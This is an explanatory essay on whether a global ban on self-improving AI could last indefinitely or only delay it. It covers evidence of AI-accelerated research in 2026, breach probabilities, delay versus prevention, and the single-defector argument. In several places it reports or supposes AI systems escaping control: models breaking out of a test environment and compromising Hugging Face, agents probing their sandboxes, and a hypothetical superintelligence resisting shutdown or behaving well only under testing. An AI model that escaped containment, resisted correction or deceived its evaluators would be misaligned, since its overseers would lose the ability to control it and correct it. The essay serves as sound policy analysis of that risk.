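# Can Self-Improving AI Be Suppressed Indefinitely, or Only Delayed?

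## What self-improving AI is and why some want it stopped

Self-improving AI is AI that can do the research needed to build more capable successors. Some researchers, writers and legislators want a worldwide halt before anyone builds it, because they expect it to lead to machines that people cannot control. Others doubt this danger and think a halt would mean giving up very large benefits.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at all of them. AI research is an intellectual task, so an AGI could in principle take it over. *Self-improving AGI* is general AI that can do the research that produces its own more capable successors. People in the industry usually speak of recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they use the phrase inconsistently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: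 The jagged frontier* (2026) uses it for any process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* uses it only for models that build better versions of themselves without human input. RSI in OpenAI's loose sense was well under way by December 2026, but no public evidence shows that RSI without human input had begun.

### Training, compute and algorithms

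A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. *Training* adjusts them. A computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Doing this over an enormous amount of text is called pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which developers set the model tasks, such as repairing a broken program, and adjust the weights to make whatever earned a good score more likely. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that these basic steps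 have changed much less than the problems the models can solve.

Any aims a model has come from its training rather than from code written line by line, so they may differ from the ones its developers intended. An AI pursuing unintended aims is an example of *misalignment*.

How good a model is depends on two things, compute and algorithms. *Compute* is the computing power that goes into the model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, perform 10^26 FLOP in a little under four months. Algorithms are the methods that turn this arithmetic into ability. *Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute. If a new method halves the FLOP a model needs, a laboratory can train the same model at half the cost, or spend the same amount and get a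 better model.

Opinions differ on whether algorithms or hardware matter more. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, guessed algorithms when he spoke to Kantrowitz (2025) in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. He compared AI with the simulation of bodies moving under gravity, where better algorithms have brought larger gains over the years than better hardware. His guess bears on self-improvement because an AI can work on algorithms directly. A new chip factory takes years to build, whereas a laboratory can use a better training method in its next run.

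### The feedback loop

Researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, then train the next model with the ideas that work. That model is better at research, so the next round of ideas comes sooner. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes leading companies already working this way. One early example was AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google built on its Gemini model in 2025. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, AlphaEvolve made a key piece of Gemini's own architecture run 23% faster.

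The loop runs away only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The gaps are then twelve months, six, three and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only two years. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If each round doubles both the speed of research and the work needed for the next step, the gaps stay at twelve months. If the difficulty grows faster than the speed, progress slows even though the AI keeps improving.

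The parts of research that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up the whole. If writing code takes up a quarter of a laboratory's effort, then making it instant speeds up research by only a third, since the other three quarters take as long as before. If AI did four fifths of all the work instantly, research would go only five times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a rather poor measure of how fast research is moving. The experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the automation could go, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect automation in real laboratories.

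### How far the loop had gone by December 2026

AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026. According to Xataka, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase at Anthropic, its developer.

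Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, nonetheless found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and found that humans remained involved even where AI was taking over components of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the share of code changes that engineers handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The article also reports that the laboratory's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had climbed about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few months of data could easily hide a modest speed-up, so the result is stronger evidence against a dramatic acceleration than against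 a small one.

But in a later interview, published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because he was using the phrase loosely, to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Xataka notes that he gave no details and also credited bets the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also had to justify a $205 billion spending plan to nervous investors.

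Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, growth in compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder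 of Anthropic, accepted this limit on outside scrutiny, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

OpenAI's measurements show that its agents helped more with some research tasks than others. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks they could finish alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. The company said in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026),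 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some insiders expected faster progress. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI they thought full recursive self-improvement would start within 3 to 12 months, iXBT reported in October.

### The case for a halt and the case against

People who want a halt argue that developers can watch what a model does and adjust its weights when it does wrong, but have no reliable way to read its aims. This is tolerable with a weak system, because people can retrain it or switch it off. A misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to prevent both, since either would stop it from achieving its aims, and by definition it would be far more capable than the people trying to correct it. It might also behave well while it was being tested.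 The first serious mistake could then be one that nobody is able to undo, and self-improvement shortens the time in which anyone might notice the problem. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity," in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Supporters of a ban also point to smaller failures of control. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists several, including an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face.

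Opponents of a halt argue first that the world would lose benefits from AI, which has already changed parts of biology. The protein-folding program AlphaFold earned Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize, and Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded to build on that work, has 17 candidate molecules in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, so a ban would remove one of the better tools for making AI safe. Opponents also doubt the danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, although they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.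 That judgment covers only existing models, while the argument for a halt is about future ones. But because nobody has observed a superintelligence, the forecast that it would escape correction rests on reasoning that people dispute.

### The demand to stop, from 2000 to 2026

The idea of deliberately giving up a dangerous technology is older than today's AI, and an exchange in 2000 already contained most of the present dispute. In April of that year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in *Wired* magazine. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and dated his unease to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Joy thought that physicists had failed to head off a nuclear arms race after building the atomic bomb, and he wanted his own generation to do better. He called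 *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, the "only realistic alternative" (quoted from the passage reproduced by the policy institute IATP). Kurzweil answered that October, in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), that the developments were inevitable and that people should oversee them under ethical guidelines instead.

In September 2025 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Yudkowsky had argued against relinquishing the technology years earlier. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley research organization where both men work, published a draft treaty under which governments would limit the compute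 anyone may use to train AI.

The demand reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term broadly enough to include AI that only matches people, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI. The day before they presented the bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass, and by December it had not become law.

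Even if the politics changed and governments agreed to stop, someone would still have to enforce the halt in every country for as long as the danger lasted. If a halt can last indefinitely, people have to decide whether they want it to be permanent and what they would give up to enforce it. If it can only delay the technology, its value depends on how long the delay is and what people do with the time.

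## Delaying a technology, preventing it and solving its danger

People arguing over a halt often use "stop", "delay" and "prevent" as if they meant the same thing. A *delay* means that the technology arrives later, with the same danger unless people use the extra time to reduce it. *Prevention* means that it never arrives. A *solution* means that avoiding the danger no longer depends on maintaining a ban. A reliable way to give AI the aims its makers intend would go a long way toward a solution, provided that everyone who builds powerful AI used it.

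A ban is a policy, and it may not produce the outcome its sponsors wanted, whether that is delaying a technology, preventing it or solving its danger. A *permanent ban*, such as the one in the bill from Sanders and Casar, is meant never to be lifted. But if a laboratory defies the law after fifteen years and builds the banned technology, the ban has only delayed the technology, by fifteen years at most. Building a banned technology despite the ban is a *breach*.

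An *indefinite ban* has no end date, but governments may lift it when the world meets stated conditions. The condition or plan for ending it safely is its *exit*. An indefinite ban with an exit is designed as a long delay, because its drafters expect the technology to arrive later and in better circumstances. It is a delay only if someone can meet the conditions. If they require a proof that nobody can ever give, the ban becomes permanent even though no legislature voted for a permanent ban.

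OpenAI took a position of this kind in September 2026, when it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company said the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices, so evidence of safety would not be enough by itself to justify going ahead.

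### Danger that builds up and danger of a single passage

Whether a delay helps depends partly on the kind of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarizes the distinction. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. For example, waiting an hour before crossing a rotten bridge makes the crossing no safer unless somebody spends the hour repairing the bridge.

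The danger that supporters of a halt fear most, a first superintelligence with the wrong aims, looks mainly like a transition risk. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe whenever it happens, and that all other dangers together carry 0.1% a year. If people build it today, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. If they wait fifty years without making the transition safer, that chance falls to 76%, because they also face fifty years of the other dangers. If they use the fifty years to halve the danger of the transition, it rises to 86%.

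AI also carries state risk, because a capable model in daily use has repeated chances to go wrong. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of risk in an economic model of an AI laboratory. State risk accrues with every month at a given level of ability, and transition risk with every gain in ability. Slowing research spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. Slower research can still be worthwhile in the model, but only because safety researchers learn more before each new level arrives, and their knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. The laboratory can also gain that knowledge without delay. When Gan moved computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51% and every new ability still arrived on its original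 date. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the result illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

A ban that came into force before anyone had built dangerous models would avoid the state risk of having them around, but not other state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, since new technology may supply protection against it and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. They accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding the dangerous experiments altogether. Merely changing the date of the same experiments leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the yearly risk more than doubles when the pace of experiments doubles. In that case, going slowly is safer in itself. People who worry about a fast feedback loop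 in AI research are in effect assuming that this is the case, since a faster loop leaves less time to catch mistakes.

### How a period of risk ends

Daniel Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015) considers the combined risk from a series of AI projects. A fast takeoff is a rapid climb in AI ability from roughly human level to far beyond it. Dewey argues that if every project carries some risk of a catastrophic takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. At a 1% risk per project, the chance of survival falls to about half after seventy projects, even though each looked fairly safe when it began. He identifies four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk.

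- International coordination: governments jointly restrict dangerous projects, or run a single project together.
- Sovereign AI: an AI that acts in the world on its own judgment keeps dangerous projects from succeeding.
- An AI-empowered project: a group keeps a powerful AI under its control and uses its abilities to the same end.
- Another decisive technological advantage: some invention other than AI puts one group far enough ahead to do this.

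Sovereign AI and the AI-empowered project both require someone to build very powerful AI and get it right, so ending the period of risk means first taking the risk of building it. International coordination is the only strategy that doesn't need one group to win a decisive lead, but the danger returns if the coordination fails. A treaty that worked would prevent the technology for as long as it lasted, but it would solve the danger only if governments used it to make the technology safe.

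Dewey also thought that any workable strategy has to allow for projects that cannot or will not control their AI properly. A laboratory discovery is therefore not enough to solve the problem. If one company learns how to build a safe superintelligence but a rival finds the method too slow or expensive, the rival's project is as risky as before.

The year before, Dewey had been doubtful about grand plans of this kind. In his slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), he judged that planning and enacting a complete solution was "probably too hard" for lack of information. He preferred to improve, step by step, future people's understanding of the risks, their coordination and their knowledge of technical safety. Drawing on the history of climate science, he warned that this might take tens to hundreds of years. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals,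 Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) listed regulation and confinement of AI among the most promising measures for the medium term. For the long term, they favored ways of building AI that would have acceptable values, either by learning them from people or by having a humanlike design.

### How long a ban can hold

If safety work may need a century or more, a ban meant to give it enough time may have to last that long. Let *p* be the chance that someone breaches the ban in a given year, given that it has held until then. The chance that the ban lasts *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 1%, it has a 90% chance of lasting a decade, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

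Better enforcement makes a ban last proportionally longer. If it cuts the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years instead of a hundred. But as long as that chance stays constant, however small, the probability that the ban is still in place falls toward zero.

A ban can last forever only if the yearly chance of a breach, *p*, shrinks fast enough. For small *p*, 1 − *p* is almost the same as *e*^−*p*, so multiplying the ban's yearly chances of survival together gives roughly *e* to the minus the sum of all the yearly chances of breach. Statisticians use the same formula for patients and machines, and call the running total the cumulative hazard; *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on predicting falls, derives the formula. The ban fails sooner or later if the total grows without limit, but has a real chance of never failing if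 the total stays finite. For example, if the yearly chance of a breach starts at 1% and halves every twenty years, the total over all future years is about 0.29, and the ban has a roughly 75% chance (*e*^−0.29) of lasting forever.

| Yearly chance of breach | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
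| 1% at first, half that after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on | 70% | 45% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All of these figures are illustrative. No estimate of *p* for a ban on AGI deserves much trust, and nobody has tried such a ban. Still, the table shows what someone has to assume to believe that prevention can last. In the bottom row, half of the total danger of breach falls in the first twenty years, so the ban has to survive its most fragile period and then keep getting stronger. It could do so if inspectors got better, or if building AGI became as disreputable as selling people. But cheaper training may instead raise the yearly chance of breach.

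One reason not to read the numbers too gloomily is that uncertainty about *p* raises the estimated chance that a ban will last. Suppose an observer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The chance of the ban lasting a century is then the average of 90% and 0.6%, or about 46%. Plugging the average *p* into the formula gives only 8%. If the ban did last a century, the observer could be more than 99% sure that *p* was 0.1%.

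A breach of a ban on self-improving AI need not end in disaster. The banned system might behave well, or the authorities might find it and shut it down. If one breach in five ended in disaster, and governments restored the ban after the other four, a 1% yearly chance of breach would mean a 0.2% yearly chance of disaster, and the world would have an 82% chance of getting through a century without one. This is a fair argument for an imperfect ban, but it depends heavily on governments restoring the ban after each breach, which would be hard if the breach had shown everyone else how to build the system.

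### Hard cases

OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in 2026. First, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August. Second, after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped that training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would keep the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more attack testing of its own systems, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, after OpenAI's agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws,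 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The September halt delayed OpenAI's best models by eleven days, but it may not have delayed the world's first self-improving AGI at all, because there was no global halt. During the August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own guardrails already prevented the behavior that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded of the two companies that "neither is stopping." OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost."

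OpenAI made changes during the pause, and some of them outlasted it. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was training frontier models without live internet access and had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. These changes probably made an escape from the training environment less likely, but they don't solve the problem, because the containment has to hold against each stronger model. OpenAI also said that it would never resume training the model involved in the incident. This is prevention on a very small scale, since it doesn't stop anyone from training a similar model.

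A treaty that bans AGI for thirty years and then lapses is a delay by its own terms. If the chance of breach is 1% a year, the treaty has a 74% chance of lasting the full thirty years. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in year ten, the treaty postpones it by about twenty years rather than thirty, and by less if a breach comes first. The treaty could be renewed, but each renewal is another occasion for it to fail. If each renewal has a 90% chance of being agreed, the chance of three in a row is 73%, before counting any breaches. A treaty that stays in force until governments cancel it avoids that weakness, because it continues if they do nothing.

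A ban that governments lift once someone has shown the technology to be safe is harder to classify, because the outcome depends on the test. If the evidence is sound and every later builder has to use the safe method, the ban has allowed time for a solution. If an unsafe system passes the test, the ban has only delayed the technology, and perhaps done harm, since people will trust a system that has passed. If no system ever passes, the ban has prevented the technology.

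OpenAI proposed something close to this for the whole industry on 30 November 2026, in an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the proposal would limit how far AI may exceed people, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. The company also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, so it accepts, at least in its public statements, that its delay might become prevention. Altman and Brockman added that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could escape human control. If they are right, solving misalignment would remove only part of the danger, and a ban that ended once misalignment was solved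 would end too soon.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using a limited AGI, an "AI nanny", to hold back stronger ones. It would postpone the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world beyond prediction, while people worked out how to get through it well. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would suppress technologies that threatened its mission and work to end disease and scarcity. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

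Under this plan, the nanny delays the Singularity. If the 200 years ran out with the hard problems unsolved, Goertzel suggested launching it again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. If people solved them after twenty years, they would still have to wait out the other 180, which he thought was a minor drawback. His academic paper on the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a version that holds the Singularity back "eternally", which would be prevention. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* mentions a third version, which holds stronger AI back until certain conditions are met.

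But every version requires someone to build a superhuman AGI and give it power over the whole world, which creates one large transition risk to postpone another. In Dewey's terms, the nanny is a sovereign AI. According to a LessWrong summary, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thought this implausible, because the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself, and the nanny would not rewrite itself. He has a point, but it does not help with choosing the right goals in the first place, which he admitted was a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw after the nanny was already running.

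Goertzel was also confident because he expected an AI with an explicit list of goals that its designers could write. He conceded that the job might be harder if the designers poorly understood the system's inner workings. Today's neural networks, which get their aims from training, are much closer to that harder case. A nanny built with current methods would therefore have the same problem it was meant to give people time to solve.

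## The argument that one defector is enough

A ban on self-improving AGI can last indefinitely only if the yearly chance of a breach keeps shrinking. Many people expect that chance to grow instead, because a single defector can undo the ban. Their argument has four premises.

1. People can build self-improving AGI.
2. Somebody will always want to.
3. One success, anywhere, changes the world for everyone.
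4. The means of building it spread, so more and more people become able to.
5. Therefore only restraint that is unanimous and never ends can prevent it.

People who make this argument usually add that such restraint is impossible, so a ban can only delay the technology. That claim needs its own defense, because a ban can hold without everyone's agreement if governments find and stop the unwilling before they finish. But most laws, such as those against burglary, are worth having even if people sometimes break them, whereas a ban on self-improving AGI may have to work every time.

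### Two early statements by Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban, made this argument twice while he still opposed one. The first time was in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), where he answered Bill Joy's 2000 article proposing relinquishment. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that this assumed "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess." He argued that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries would adopt a policy against AI. Computers would meanwhile keep improving, which would bring AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then smaller factions, then a lone hacker in a basement, until finally it could be created by accident. He challenged anyone who proposed to stop the progress of computers instead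 to first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He also explained why AI is harder to suppress than cloning or genetically modified food. Opponents of those technologies only need to keep them too rare to affect society much, but stopping AI or nanotechnology, which he called catalytic technologies, requires that nobody ever develop them.

Yudkowsky (2008) put the argument in a more general form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

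- *Local*: one group with enough talent, money and determination can do it alone. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy.
- *Majoritarian*: most members of a large group, such as voters or governments, have to go along, but a few can refuse. Slowing down a dangerous technology is majoritarian. He thought such strategies difficult but sometimes workable, given decades.
- *Unanimous*: everyone has to go along, because one defector or a small group can defeat it. Halting a dangerous technology altogether tends to need a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible.

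He illustrated the hopeless case with a deck of cards. If a single AI could destroy humanity, and no AI, however well-meaning, could stop people from building more, then each new AI is another card from the deck, and sooner or later somebody deals the ace of clubs, the AI that destroys humanity. Building AIs that choose to stay below a fixed level of ability would not help unless they could also prevent anyone from building stronger ones.

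In the same picture, each attempt to breach a leaky ban is a card. But in 2008 Yudkowsky thought the hopeless case was unlikely, because he expected that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would probably settle the outcome for everyone. That AI could ruin the world, but it might also protect it, so he wanted researchers to build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. This is a local strategy, though he called the technical challenge extremely difficult.

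### Whether the technology is bound to arrive

Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the claim that a possible technology will eventually exist. His *technological completion conjecture* is that people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

A ban on AGI would not meet that condition for escape, because the rest of science would continue. People would go on making better chips, studying the brain and writing better software, all of which make AGI easier to build. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to hope that the conjecture fails in this one case, and that AGI can stay unbuilt while everything around it advances. That could happen. Bostrom offered a conjecture with no dates, and it would be false if people never developed even one important ability,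 but they would have to keep choosing not to develop it after doing so had become easy.

There is little doubt that AGI is possible. Human brains already do what an AGI would do, and no known law of nature limits that ability to living tissue. Superintelligence has no existing example to show that it is possible, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why AI would improve until it reached exactly human level and then stop permanently.

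It is less certain that a *catastrophic* technology is bound to arrive. In a 2020 essay, Jeffrey Ladish argued that future technology will cause human extinction unless countries coordinate. He used Bostrom's metaphor of humanity drawing marbles from an urn, in which a black marble is an invention that destroys the civilization that makes it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "will" was far too strong. Ladish answered that he was assuming only continued progress in key areas such as computing and biotechnology. Hanson said he was assuming much more, and Ladish admitted he was also assuming that this progress would lead people to discover a self-sustaining process that kills everyone, such as an intelligence explosion or an engineered organism. Hanson called this quite out of line with past experience of technology. Ladish agreed, but thought it was in line with evolution, in which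 new forms of life have sometimes displaced old ones. Hanson replied that species don't tend to destroy themselves through a single improvement.

Hanson was right about technology in general, because steady progress doesn't by itself mean that a fatal invention will come. His objection is weaker against the claim that AGI will arrive, since companies are already trying to build it, but it still applies to the claim that AGI will be fatal. Ladish thought the danger close to inevitable, yet he could imagine technology staying below the fatal level for the next 100 to 500 years, and felt sure of the danger only over a thousand years or more.

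### Whether somebody will always want to build it

Ladish has good evidence that somebody will defect. American physicists built the atomic bomb for fear that Nazi Germany would build it first, and the hydrogen bomb for fear that another rival would. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program, partly for fear of an American one, although as far as anyone knows the United States had nothing comparable. In each case fear of a rival was enough to make people build something purely destructive. AGI would also offer profit, better medicine and military power. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that if one country limits its research, others may speed up theirs to get ahead.

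But this fear depends on what governments believe about their rivals. A government that can verify that nobody else is building AGI loses one of its main reasons to build it. If it also believes that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own citizens, it has a strong reason not to. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, Root (2026) extended a game-theory model of the race to include dangers such as misalignment and proliferation, and found that these could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation would depend on governments taking the dangers seriously, and in September 2026 the American president was still promising to encourage superintelligence.

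Interest can also fade, and norms can hold for a long time. As Ladish notes, only nine countries had nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima, fewer than many people had thought possible. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to keep their own research on recombinant DNA from creating dangerous organisms.

A norm against building AGI would have to hold among everyone able to build it, and this gets harder as their number grows. Ladish describes the problem as the *unilateralist's curse*: when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose 20 well-meaning organizations are able to build AGI, and each has a 95% chance of judging it too dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 36%, compared with 86% for three such organizations.

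Real organizations do not judge independently, because shared evidence, a treaty or the fear of prison can move all 20 the same way. Norms are useful partly for this reason. If each organization's chance of holding back rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that all 20 do rises from 36% to 82%. The claim that somebody will always want to build AGI is therefore weak while only a few groups could do it and becomes strong once many can, so much depends on how quickly that ability spreads.

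### Whether one success is enough

One breach would be decisive if the resulting AI improved so quickly that nobody could respond in time. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a takeoff *hard* if an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, and *soft* if people have enough time to keep intervening.

Suppose a secret project begins with a hundredth of the ability that the rest of the world could use against it, and the rest of the world does not improve. If the project's ability doubles every month, it closes the gap in less than seven months. If it doubles every year, closing the gap takes more than six years, which gives inspectors many chances to notice the project.

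If AI improves itself slowly, a majority can contain a defector, so the ban becomes a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's own classification. He described such a world in 2008 and compared it with civilization before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and a defector could do damage but could not cause a global catastrophe. J. Storrs Hall, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss in their survey, gave an economic reason to expect a lone project to improve slowly. He argued that an AGI improving itself in isolation would fall behind the society around it, so it would do better to specialize and trade for everything else. Hall still thought that a community of AGIs trading with one another could leave people behind.

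A ban would make containment harder in one way, because several proposals in the survey rely on safe AGIs to detect and stop a rogue one. A world that had given up AGI would have to use inspectors, police and weaker AI instead. But the defector would have to work in secret with few chips and few colleagues, and would probably start much further back than a company working legally.

A slow start may not stay slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that stays soft for ten years and gives people a false sense of security, until a hardware breakthrough turns it into a hard one. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 was far from a runaway, but people were still making the most important contributions, so it doesn't settle the matter. The claim that one success is enough is therefore plausible but unproven. Supporters of a ban need some version of it to justify such a drastic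 policy, while their opponents use it to argue that the policy can't work.

### How fast the means spread

In 2001 Yudkowsky described the intelligence needed to create AI as far above human ability but slowly falling as computers improved. Once it fell to the level of the most capable AI project, somebody would build AI. In the 2008 chapter he joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops one point every 18 months.

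AI got easier to build as computers improved, but the leading models still came from a few very rich companies, not lone hackers. These companies ran huge numbers of specialized chips for months, and only a handful of factories can make the best of those chips. While this remains true, governments have something physical to control. A reader of Ladish's essay objected to comparing research to random draws from an urn, because research aims at particular things. He also doubted that anyone could build a deadly AI in a basement without their purchases or energy use setting off alarms.

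Another reader thought AI unusually hard to coordinate on, because it consists entirely of information, which is easy to copy and hide, and because work close to the dangerous region is likely to be very profitable. Easy copying is a serious problem for a ban that comes late, since the scarcity of chips makes it hard to train a frontier model but does much less to stop a thief from copying one that somebody else has trained. The compute needed for any given level of ability also keeps falling, so fixed limits on chips stop fewer and fewer people.

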